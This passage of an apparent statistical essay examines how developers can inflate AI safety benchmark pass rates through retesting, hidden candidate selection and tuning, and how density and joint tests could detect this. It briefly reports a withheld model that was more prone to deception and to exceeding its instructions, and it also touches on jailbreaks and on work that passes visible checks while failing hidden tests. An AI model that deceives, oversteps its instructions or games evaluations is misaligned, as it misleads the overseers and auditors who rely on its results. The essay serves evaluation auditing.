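A developer might also repeat a benchmark only when it is the only one failed. Exactly one benchmark fails in 5/32 of cases, and half of these pass on the second attempt, so the joint pass rate rises to 7/64, or 10.9 percent. Inside the passing region, first runs that passed contribute f(x), and successful repeats add f(x)/2 for each of the five benchmarks, for a total density of 3.5 f(x). Just outside the joint boundary, there are only failed repeats of the one failing benchmark, with density f(x)/2.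 The density ratio is 7 across the joint boundary but again 33/31 at each single threshold. Separate tests at each threshold therefore couldn't distinguish this process from a repeat of the whole suite, although it produces many more joint passes.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who uses a different model for each benchmark. If the developer can choose freely among three independent models for every benchmark, the published row of scores shows five passes 51.3 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of the three models passes all five is only 9.1 percent, so when the row shows five passes, usually no single model has passed them all.

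*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks in 2025 and that the results were "fudged a little bit". Those benchmarks measured ability rather than safety, and they had no pass marks. The case still shows that, under a rule with several thresholds, an auditor first has to establish that all the scores belong to one model.

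### Choosing among candidates

Suppose the developer prepares 20 independent candidates and runs the suite once on each. The chance that at least one passes all five benchmarks is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or 47 percent. The effect on the densities depends on which results the developer publishes and how it chooses them.

If all 20 results appear, the record is an unselected sample and its density has no jump. If the developer publishes only one candidate, picking a passing candidate if there is one and a random candidate otherwise, the density is 27.5 times as high just inside the joint boundary as just outside it. Even the separate tests would have a jump to detect, with a density ratio of 2.66.

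More likely, candidates that fail never appear in the data, which leaves no failing side to compare with the passing side. A density test would reject, but it would also reject if every developer honestly kept unsafe models off the market. Ishihara and Sawada treat such missing cases as another form of precise decision. They re-examined a study of Romanian secondary schools in which students who had missed a place at a better school may have been less likely to take the final exam and so to have a result in the data. The original conclusion held for students from selective schools but not for those from towns with only two schools.

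A developer can also select a candidate without leaving a jump in the density, by publishing the one whose weakest score is highest. That candidate passes every threshold exactly when at least one of the 20 does, so the joint pass rate is again 47 percent. The density of the published scores is 20 f(x) H(m)¹⁹, where m is the weakest score in x and H(m) is the chance that another candidate's weakest score lies below m. It is continuous across the boundary because the developer ranks candidates by their scores, not by whether they pass. But it changes steeply there. With normally distributed scores, the density a tenth of a standard deviation inside the boundary is about 1.6 times the density a tenth outside, so a test with a wide bandwidth could reject because of the slope rather than a jump.

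The best-documented case of hidden selection comes from Chatbot Arena, which ranks models and has no pass mark. Members of the public vote between answers from two anonymous models, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper counted 27 private variants that Meta tested from January to March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. It found no private variants from academic laboratories.

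Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so chance alone can explain the difference. A developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

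Singh and colleagues also simulated larger searches, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from 10 variants in another. Such searches do raise scores, because the best of several noisy scores is higher on average than a single one.

Variants of one model resemble each other, which reduces the benefit of having many. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a published lead must be to remain convincing after a hidden search. In its scenarios, 27 related variants call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. As a rough guide, if the same equivalence held for the five benchmarks here, the chance that at least one of 27 variants passes everything would be 15 to 45 percent instead of 58 percent.

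An outsider can't narrow that range much, because it depends on how strongly the unpublished scores are correlated. Yang and Chen had full access to one family of models, and their estimate of the correlation still depended on the method: it was 0.90 when they pooled all test items and 0.46 when they used the average score that determines the ranking. They also checked 394 cases on another public leaderboard in which a model ranked just above one from a different provider. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even assuming no hidden selection.

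*GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication as common among model providers. Failing candidates rarely become public, but in September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Withholding it was presumably right, but an auditor who collected scores only from released models would have no entry for it, and the data would look the same if OpenAI had discarded twenty such models.

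### Tuning towards the whole suite

Lastly, a developer can raise the scores themselves by choosing training examples that resemble the benchmarks, or by adjusting the prompts, tools and other evaluation settings. If scores are normally distributed, raising every score by half a standard deviation increases the share of candidates that pass all five benchmarks from 3.1 to 15.8 percent, and raising every score by a full standard deviation increases it to 42.2 percent. On a benchmark of 100 items, a standard deviation may be only 4 or 5 percentage points. A shift of 1.15 standard deviations increases the share as much as allowing three attempts at every benchmark.

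Moving a smooth density to the right leaves it smooth, so no density test can detect the shift. The result is the smooth excess described earlier, produced on purpose.

It is hard for outsiders to check whether a company tuned its evaluation settings to get a better result. When Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the same week of September 2026, the published results made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for programming tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, objects that companies often publish such results with very little information about the prompts, the tools, the sampling strategy or the harness, the software that runs a model through the tasks. Two scores on the same benchmark may therefore not be comparable, though the missing information doesn't prove that anyone tuned the settings.

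The evidence on training is similarly indirect. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers get high scores on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, by tailoring their methods too closely to its tasks. They also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then using it to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators kept the funding secret until o3 was announced, and only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Neither case shows how much the scores shifted.

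Developers can adapt even to a test they never see if they receive enough scores from it. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that by 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition, had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

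Tuning does leave a jump if the developer checks the scores after every round and stops as soon as they all pass, because the decision to stop then depends on exactly where the thresholds are, as it does in a retest. But careful safety work often proceeds this way too.

### The objection from honest repair

When a model fails the safety suite, the developer can find the cause, retrain the model, run the suite again and report the version that passes. This isn't cheating, and a safety rule exists partly to bring about this response. But the decision to retest depended on failing, so the density of reported scores jumps at the thresholds. The null hypothesis of every density test is therefore false even when the rule works as intended.

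The size of the jump may help a little in telling repair from luck. Suppose every candidate that fails is repaired, raising each of its five scores by one standard deviation, and then retested once. About 44 percent of candidates then pass all five benchmarks. Among those that pass the other four benchmarks, the density of the remaining score is 1.21 times as high just above its threshold as just below it, compared with 2.03 times for a retest without repair. Real improvement makes the jump smaller because many more second runs land near the threshold, on both sides, while the number of first runs that passed stays the same.

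An auditor who found a ratio of 1.21 still couldn't conclude that the developers had repaired their models, because the same ratio would arise if about 21 percent of developers reran the suite hoping for better luck and the rest accepted their first result. The joint pass rate would then be only 3.8 percent instead of 44 percent, but the auditor couldn't use that difference without knowing how often the original candidates would have passed.

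The objection applies even more strongly to tuning. Suppose one developer raises all five scores by one standard deviation by making the model safer, and another raises them by the same amount by training on material that resembles the benchmarks. If both retest once after a failure, their reported scores have the same joint density everywhere, not only the same jump at each threshold, so no test that uses only these scores can distinguish them. The models differ in how they behave on requests outside the benchmarks.

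That difference can be large, and both kinds of improvement can occur together. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, gives AI models visible development tests, then scores their work on hidden ones. Choosing the attempt with the best visible score raised the average hidden score from 25.8 to 32.2 points, about half the gain that a perfect choice would have achieved, so selecting on visible results did find better work. But 134 of 896 attempts at software tasks (15 percent) passed every visible check and scored zero on the hidden tests, so passing every visible check did not guarantee the quality the checks were supposed to measure. These were not safety tests, so the 15 percent figure can't be carried over to safety evaluations.

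A failure followed by an adjustment and a release looks the same from outside whether a developer honestly repaired its models or adjusted them only as far as the tests required. OpenAI's releases in late 2026 are an example. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after confirming that it was withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the refusal boundaries of both new models after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) had got worse. Mowshowitz approved of OpenAI reporting this openly and judged the problem partly mitigated.

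Repetition is not suspicious in itself, because the outputs of AI models vary from run to run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which examines AI programming agents, distinguishes selecting a good piece of work, which takes only a few attempts if someone first checks that the work follows the rules, from ranking the agents, which takes tens of runs. A developer may likewise repeat a safety evaluation to measure the model more accurately.

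Whether such repeats leave a trace depends on what prompts them. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, publicly retracted two published runs because scores close to zero in one part of the test pointed to a technical fault. It kept the old certificates on record and evaluated the models again. It later improved its software and reran every model on the leaderboard. Even if the benchmark had a pass mark, neither step would be likely to create a jump there, because the first retests followed scores far below any plausible threshold and the later reruns did not depend on the scores at all. Even an honest developer could create such a jump by retesting only after narrow failures.

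## Whether density tests work with the data that AI evaluations produce

A joint density test needs many independent cases near the joint boundary. It also needs thresholds that were fixed in advance and a record that includes failures, and the scores should be close to continuous. Evaluation data from frontier models, the most advanced AI models, meet almost none of these conditions.

Two other sources come closer to providing the data that density tests need. One is a large public leaderboard, such as Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), it had scores for 4,576 open models on six benchmarks when it closed to submissions in March 2025. The other is a complete log of one developer's evaluation runs, if an auditor can get it.

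| Condition | Frontier models | Open LLM Leaderboard | One developer's full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases near the boundary | No | Yes | Only if the developer tests many candidates |
| Independent cases | Partly | No, many entries share a base model | No, many runs share a model |
| Near-continuous scores | On large benchmarks only | On large benchmarks only | On large benchmarks only |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Rarely as numbers | No | If the developer's own rule has numbers |
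| Visible failures | No | Yes, once submitted | Yes |

### How many cases a test needs

The sample sizes below are original calculations for a two-sided sign test at the 5 percent level that detects the jump four times out of five. If a share s of the cases near the boundary pass, the number of cases needed is

n = [(0.98 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − 0.5)]²,

where 0.98 is half of 1.96 and 0.84 is the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution. The table applies the formula to two simple cases and to the earlier example in which developers repeat a suite of five independent benchmarks once after any failure.

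| Situation | Share on the passing side | Nearby cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent of nearby cases pass | 70% | 47 |
| 60 percent of nearby cases pass | 60% | 194 |
| Every developer retests, joint boundary | 67.0% | 65 |
| Every developer retests, one benchmark's threshold | 51.6% | about 8,000 |
| One developer in ten retests, joint boundary | 52.4% | about 3,400 |
| One developer in ten retests, one benchmark's threshold | 50.2% | about 800,000 |

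The 65 cases near the joint boundary are harder to find than cases near a single threshold, because only about 9 percent of the reported models near benchmark A's threshold pass the other four benchmarks. To get 13 usable cases for each of the five benchmarks, the auditor needs roughly 140 models near each threshold, still far fewer than the 8,000 needed for a separate test.

The total number of models needed depends on what counts as near. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, each threshold is at the median, and "near" means within a tenth of a standard deviation. About 8 percent of models would then be near a given threshold, and 3.7 percent would be near the joint boundary. The joint test would need about 1,800 models in total, and a separate test would need about 100,000.

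These numbers grow faster as retesting becomes rarer. If one developer in a hundred retests, the joint test needs more than 300,000 cases near the boundary. Faridani (2025), in *When is p-hacking detectable?*, proves a related result for p-hacking, the practice of trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable. When true effects vary and the share of p-hackers is only of the order of 1/√n, no valid test of the published results detects them more often than it raises false alarms.

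Testing many boundary points one by one requires especially large samples. Samiahulin simulated such tests for treatment effects rather than densities, with two scores and 79 points along the boundary. The method should have raised a false alarm in 5 percent of samples, but it did so in 36.5 percent of samples with 1,000 cases and 7.5 percent of samples with 20,000.

### How many frontier models there are

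Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. It names another 22 that it can't confidently rule out. The list stops in mid-2025 and doesn't count fine-tuned variants separately.

Even if all 33 models were near the joint boundary, a sign test would detect universal retesting a little less than half the time. In the five-benchmark example, only about one of the 33 would be that close.

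The number of models is growing, but not fast enough to change this soon. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. If there were 306, about 11 would be near the joint boundary.

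Leaderboards that include the large companies' closed models are also small. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) used the scores of 22 models on one benchmark from Stanford's HELM, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found 71 models from 15 companies on HELM.

A density test can detect little when few results fall near the threshold. In education research, *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) used a caliper test, which counts the results in a narrow band on each side of a threshold. At the standard width, the band around one significance threshold contained three results. The estimate was −0.167 with a standard error of 0.333, which corresponds to one result on one side and two on the other. A sign test needs at least six results to reject at the 5 percent level, so it could not reject with three, even if all of them fell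 on the same side.

### Why adding benchmarks makes the test weaker

A model just outside the joint boundary narrowly fails exactly one benchmark. As the number of benchmarks grows, most failing models fail several, and their scores provide no evidence about manipulation at the joint boundary. The next table uses the same assumptions as the five-benchmark example and varies only the number of benchmarks.

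| Benchmarks | Fail exactly one in a single run | Models needed for a joint test | Models needed for one separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | about 470 | about 1,500 |
| 5 | 16% | about 1,800 | about 100,000 |
| 10 | 1% | about 29,000 | about 100 million |

The density ratio across the joint boundary stays above 2 however many benchmarks there are, so the joint test weakens mainly because adding benchmarks leaves it with fewer cases. Easier benchmarks delay this decline. If models pass each benchmark 80 percent of the time, the share that fail exactly one peaks at 41 percent with four or five benchmarks, then falls to 27 percent with ten and 6 percent with twenty.

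Real benchmark scores are also far from independent. *BenchScope* (2026) estimates that the Open LLM Leaderboard's six benchmarks contain about as much information as 1.66 independent ones. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, have a rank correlation of 0.96. This overlap leaves more models near the joint boundary.

But strong correlation also puts more models near the corners, where the two thresholds meet. With a correlation of 0.96 and both thresholds at the median, more than a quarter of the models at one threshold are within a tenth of a standard deviation of the other, compared with 8 percent when scores are independent. Tests that rely on half of the nearest models passing are unreliable in corners. Making one threshold much stricter than the other leaves fewer models in the corner, but the stricter benchmark determines nearly every result and the other adds little.

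### Versions of the same model

Bugni and colleagues assume independent cases, and they checked whether a slight departure from this assumption changed their results. In the Chilean school data, they had divided each score by its standard deviation across all schools, which makes every school's rescaled score depend slightly on the other schools' scores. They repeated the test with standard deviations estimated from a separate group of 100 schools and reached the same conclusions.

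AI models depend on one another much more. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examined 2,934 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard that had at least partial information about their origins. About 60 percent were fine-tuned from another model or merged from several. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) matched 211 base models to 770 entries on the same leaderboard, an average of 3.6 entries per base model.

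Suppose these 211 families are equally large, and the side of the boundary where one member lands has a correlation of 0.5 with the side where another member of the same family lands. The 770 entries then contain as much information as about 330 independent ones. A test that treated all 770 as independent would raise false alarms about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. To correct for this, the auditor can keep one randomly chosen entry per family or calculate the standard error from the variation between families.

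Successive checkpoints, the versions of a model that a developer saves during training, are even less independent. Suppose a model's score rises steadily, and the developer stops training three checkpoints after it crosses the threshold. If the nearest 23 checkpoints include 20 below the threshold and 3 above, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.0005. But the developer made only one decision, and it is ordinary to stop once a model is good enough. Checkpoints can show when the model crossed each threshold, and whether the released checkpoint scored unusually well compared with those just before and after it.

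Rerunning one model with different random seeds measures how much its score varies by chance. If the model passes 20 of 100 reruns, its chance of passing again is about 20 percent, and a reported pass was either lucky or selected from several runs. Because all the reruns come from one model, they don't show how other developers reached their scores.

### Scores, thresholds and missing failures

Whether scores are continuous enough depends on the size of the benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) covers benchmarks with a few dozen to several hundred thousand items. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a tenth of that is 1.5 points. Scores on a 50-item benchmark move in steps of 2 points, so at most two possible scores fall within 1.5 points of the threshold. With 10,000 items, about 300 do. Frandsen's test can help with a small benchmark, but it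 handles only one score at a time.

Numerical thresholds with fixed consequences are harder to find. Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model that reaches a critical capability threshold until the model has appropriate safeguards (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). This commitment ties deployment to evaluation results, but a density test also needs a number at which the result changes.

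The threshold must be set before the scores exist. A regulator who sees the results first may reasonably put the threshold in a gap just below a group of good models. Many models will then score just above the threshold and few just below it, even though nobody has manipulated anything.

The Open LLM Leaderboard made results public and unchangeable once a developer had submitted a model, to discourage selective reporting, so submitted failures stayed visible. Developers could still test variants privately and submit only the best, as some companies did on Chatbot Arena, so a leaderboard can omit most failures even if it keeps every submitted one.

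### Has anyone tried this on AI data?

A search in December 2026 found no study that applied a density, bunching or p-hacking test to AI benchmark scores or training compute. (Bunching tests look for an excess of cases on the favourable side of a threshold.)

The nearest attempt is in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimated each model's general capability from two groups of recent benchmarks and compared the results. The first group contained nine benchmarks for which at least one of eight leading AI companies had published a score, and the second contained ten for which none had. If companies tune their models to the benchmarks they advertise, or publish only good results, the first group should give higher estimates.

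Models performed better on target benchmarks than on the others, but only by 0.12 capability units, equivalent to two or three months of normal progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often gave differences as large, with p-values between 0.1 and 0.37. This is weak evidence against widespread gaming, because the comparison used few benchmarks, averaged over all developers, and counted a benchmark as a target for every model once any of the eight companies had reported a score on it. The method could still in principle detect tuning that raises scores smoothly and leaves no jump, because it compares levels of performance.

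Other researchers have measured selective reporting in machine learning by counting successes. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid dynamics. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93 percent of the 82 articles reviewed reported that machine learning beat the traditional methods, but 79 percent of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

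A high success rate is hard to interpret without knowing what rate honest reporting would produce. In psychology, positive results appeared in 96 percent of ordinary papers but only 44 percent of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two groups of papers may have tested different kinds of hypotheses.

Training compute looks better suited to a density test. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks, so a developer might want to stay just below it. Nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimated training compute between 1 and 2 times the threshold.

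These figures are outsiders' estimates. Where Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which would smooth away any jump in the true figures. Estimation can also create a false excess at the threshold. The developer's description of Inflection-2.5 implied 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the threshold, but Epoch AI entered 10²⁵ because it assumed the model had used at least as much compute as its weaker predecessor. A density test would count the model as exactly at the threshold, though the developer did not place it there.

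Declared figures would be more precise, but someone would have to check them. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, prepared for the EU, discusses how hard it is to verify both declared and undeclared training runs.

### An industry or one developer

A density test describes the whole population that supplied the scores. Faridani's new test for p-hacking, for example, found distortions in a set of 19,155 t-statistics from 641 economics articles and none in a set of 17,680 from 5,310 medical trials. Neither result shows whether a particular article or trial is distorted.

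The same is true of AI developers. Suppose 20 developers each have ten models near the joint boundary, and 120 of the 200 models pass. The t-statistic is 40/√200, or 2.8, so the test rejects. Every developer could have nudged the results a little and got six passes out of ten, or four developers could have had ten passes each and the other 16 five each. The test gives the same result in both cases, so it can't identify which developers are responsible.

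Testing each developer separately would require much stronger evidence. If a developer has ten models, the test rejects at the 5 percent level only when at least nine fall on the same side of the threshold. But if all 20 developers are honest, there is still a 19 percent chance that at least one of them has nine or more passes. After a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, only ten out of ten is enough to reject. Even then, the developer might have repaired its failing models honestly.

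A non-significant result does not show that a developer reported honestly either. Faridani shows that reporting the best of several results can produce the same distribution as honest reporting. On a benchmark, this happens when developers publish the best of three independent runs, if chance errors are normal and equally large for every model and ability has a normally distributed component with at least two-thirds the variance of those errors. With a standard error of 4 points, that component would need a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. No test that uses only the published scores on that benchmark could then detect the selection, however many models it included.

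### Where the tests could run today

The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough models to try a joint test. If each pair of its six benchmarks had a correlation of 0.7 and each threshold were at the median, about 300 of the 4,576 models would be within a tenth of a standard deviation of the joint boundary. That would be enough to detect a density ratio of 1.5 if the models were independent, but dependence between related models would increase the number needed.

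The leaderboard has no threshold that mattered to anyone, and its benchmarks measure ability rather than safety. The lack of such a threshold makes it useful for calibration, because manipulation should produce no jump at an arbitrary threshold where passing brought no reward. Running the tests at many arbitrary thresholds would show how often they give false positives on real AI scores, whose distributions have steps and steep slopes and include related models. A new leaderboard of similar size could then support a real test if, for example, a large buyer accepted only models that passed a fixed set of benchmarks.

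An auditor with one developer's run log can see which runs followed a failure, so the auditor doesn't need a density test to find retests. The test can instead check whether the log is complete. Each candidate's first run happened before anyone knew its result, so the density of first-run scores should have no jump at the joint boundary. If the developer had deleted half of the narrow failures, two-thirds of the remaining first runs near that boundary would be passes. About 70 such runs would be enough to detect the deletion, provided they came from separately trained candidates rather than successive checkpoints of the same model.

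## Joint tests that do not depend on a jump at the threshold

Density tests miss manipulation that raises scores smoothly. An alternative is to test whether more models pass every benchmark than would be expected without manipulation. The expected number depends on how strongly unmanipulated scores are correlated across benchmarks.

### Counting joint passes

Suppose the scores on benchmarks A and B are normally distributed, both centre on their thresholds, and their correlation is r. The chance that a model passes both is

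P = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / (2π),

with the arcsine in radians. To see why, measure both scores in standard deviations and write B as r × A + √(1 − r²) × Z, where Z is a normal variable independent of A. On a plane with A on one axis and Z on the other, the models form a perfectly round cloud. The share of them in any wedge with its tip at the centre is the wedge's angle divided by 2π, the full circle. The models that pass both benchmarks fill a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), which gives the formula.

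With a correlation of 0.59, the formula gives 35 percent, the same as in the earlier example of a hidden jump, so the count alone isn't enough to distinguish the manipulation in that example from a correlation that arises without manipulation.

Correlations between honest scores also vary widely. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between capability benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a median of only 0.22. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively, down to −0.77, with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

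| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation | Joint pass rate without manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | −0.77 | 11% |
| Independent scores | 0 | 25% |
| Typical pair for agent safety | 0.22 | 29% |
| Typical pair for capability | 0.73 | 38% |
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench | 0.89 | 42% |

A joint pass rate of 35 percent would be lower than expected for two typical capability benchmarks but more than three times the expected rate for the pair in the top row. The range widens with more benchmarks. For three, the chance of passing all three is 1/8 plus the sum of the three arcsines divided by 4π. The chance is 12.5 percent for independent scores and about 33 percent if every pair has a rank correlation of 0.73.

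An auditor might try to estimate the correlation from the suspect scores themselves, but manipulation changes the correlation too. In the earlier example of a smooth excess, the scores have a rank correlation of 0.33. If the scores were jointly normal, that correlation would imply a joint pass rate of 30.6 percent, which is too close to the actual rate of 31.25 percent to look suspicious. In the hidden jump example, the gap is larger, with 30 percent predicted and 35 percent observed. But this gap shows only that the scores don't follow a joint normal distribution, which is often true of honest benchmark scores too.

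Small samples make the estimate less reliable. With seven models, *Safety, or Just Capability?* found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety measures, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Leaving out the models from one of the eight developers changed the second figure to between −0.22 and 0.39, depending on the developer. Across that range, the expected joint pass rate would vary from 21 to 32 percent.

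### Why the scores themselves are not enough

Even someone who knew the correlation exactly could not detect tuning towards the whole suite, because tuning and real improvements in safety produce the same joint density if they raise the scores by the same amounts.

A test that flags honest developers at most 5 percent of the time therefore flags dishonest ones at most 5 percent of the time. Testing more models would not change this, nor would adding benchmarks if developers tuned towards those too.

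The developer has the same problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning data overlap with a benchmark, the model's training error falls and its benchmark score rises, just as they would if the model had really improved. Detecting the overlap requires a measurement from outside the training process, such as a withheld version of the benchmark or test items written after the developer collected the training data.

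A simple model shows what an outside measurement adds. Let g be the number of points that a score gained from tuning, and let λ be the share of that gain that carries over to the outside measurement. The gap between the two measurements, after correcting for any difference in difficulty, is then

(1 − λ) × g.

If a model has memorised the test items, λ is close to 0 and nearly all of the gain shows up as a gap. If the developer trained on very similar tasks, λ may be close to 1 and the gap almost disappears. A real improvement in safety should also have a λ close to 1 if the outside measurement covers the same kind of safety.

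### Scoring higher than general ability predicts

A model's results on other benchmarks are one source of outside measurements. If a common factor explains most of the variation in scores, an auditor can estimate each model's general ability from benchmarks that have no thresholds, then check whether its scores on the benchmarks with thresholds are all higher than this estimate would predict.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a suitable model of scores. It assumes that

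score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The paper fitted this formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The *residual* is the actual score minus the score that the formula predicts, and its typical size was about 10 percentage points.

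Suppose a model scores 6 points higher than predicted on each of five benchmarks with thresholds. A 6-point residual is unremarkable when typical errors are 10 points. The average of five independent residuals has a standard error of 10/√5, or 4.5 points, so the t-statistic is only 1.3. If ten models from one developer show the same pattern, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the t-statistic rises to 4.2. A joint test can therefore detect a lift too small to notice on any single benchmark, but usually only across several models. Models from one developer tend to share strengths and weaknesses, so their residuals are less informative than this calculation assumes.

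The auditor must leave the benchmarks with thresholds out of the ability estimate. If they made up half of the benchmarks in the estimate, and all counted equally, about half of any common lift in their scores would raise the estimated ability instead of the residuals.

The main source of false positives is specialisation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had different priorities. None of the eight large companies it checked had published a GeoBench score, so a model can have a positive residual even on a benchmark its developer does not advertise. Similarly, a company that worked hard on safety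 would have positive residuals on every safety benchmark.

### Reported and unreported benchmarks

The paper's own test for gaming avoids part of this problem by comparing benchmarks that companies advertise with benchmarks they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the advertised ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. We can tell from the details of the procedure how large an effect the test could have missed.

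The unreported benchmarks tended to be newer and harder, so the paper used only benchmarks from 2024 or later. Putting the two capability estimates on one scale requires a benchmark that belongs to both groups. No benchmark does, so the paper took each one in turn as an anchor and added it to the other group as well. It averaged the gap over 20 anchors, although the two groups contain only 19 benchmarks in total. For each anchor, it also split the remaining benchmarks at random 100 times and measured the gap between the random groups. The resulting p-values had a mean of 0.22.

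These 20 p-values come from almost the same data, so they aren't 20 independent failures to find gaming. If the random gaps are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies that a gap had to reach about 0.2 to 0.25 units to be significant. At the paper's estimated rate of 0.55 units a year, that is four to six months of progress, and the tests would probably have missed any smaller effect.

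The average could also have hidden a large effect at one company. If one of eight companies had inflated its results by half a unit, or nearly a year of progress, the average gap would have been only 0.06, assuming each company had the same number of models in the data. If training for the advertised benchmarks also raised scores on the others, the comparison would have missed the part of the gain that carried over.

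*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used release dates instead. It predicted each model's score on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, from its score on the older benchmark MATH-500. Only models released after the AIME problems appeared, on February 6, 2025, could have trained on them. The regression was

logit(AIME) = α + β × logit(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after that date, otherwise 0),

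where logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)). A positive γ means that later models did better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predicted. The estimate from 90 observations was positive but not significant, with a p-value of 0.15. The paper found no clear sign of inflation but could not rule out a modest amount. A significant result would also have been ambiguous, because a new training method might help more with competition problems than with the easier ones in MATH-500.

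### Safety is not a single factor

This approach suits capability benchmarks, because one factor predicts most of them fairly well, but it doesn't suit safety benchmarks. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated abilities for 134 models on their eight benchmarks, a single factor explained only 47 percent of the variance. Three factors explained 77 percent: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. The correlation between strictness and truthfulness was 0.01.

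Models that do well on HarmBench usually do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, so an auditor who assumed one general "safety" factor would wrongly expect them to do well on both. The auditor would need a separate prediction from each factor, and enough models to estimate the factors. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which used 18 models, a standard procedure for choosing the number of factors retained none.

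Results from one set of safety benchmarks may also be of little use for predicting results on the next set. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds, the software that runs a model through its tasks. About 59 percent of the variance came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. The coefficient that measures whether a model's overall position would stay the same with different benchmarks and scaffolds was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this estimate was very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.88.

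Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, reached a similar conclusion from 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measured the same concept often ranked the models quite differently. Sometimes benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks with the same subject. The accuracy score on BBQ, meant to measure bias, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, so a model could do better on it by reasoning better.

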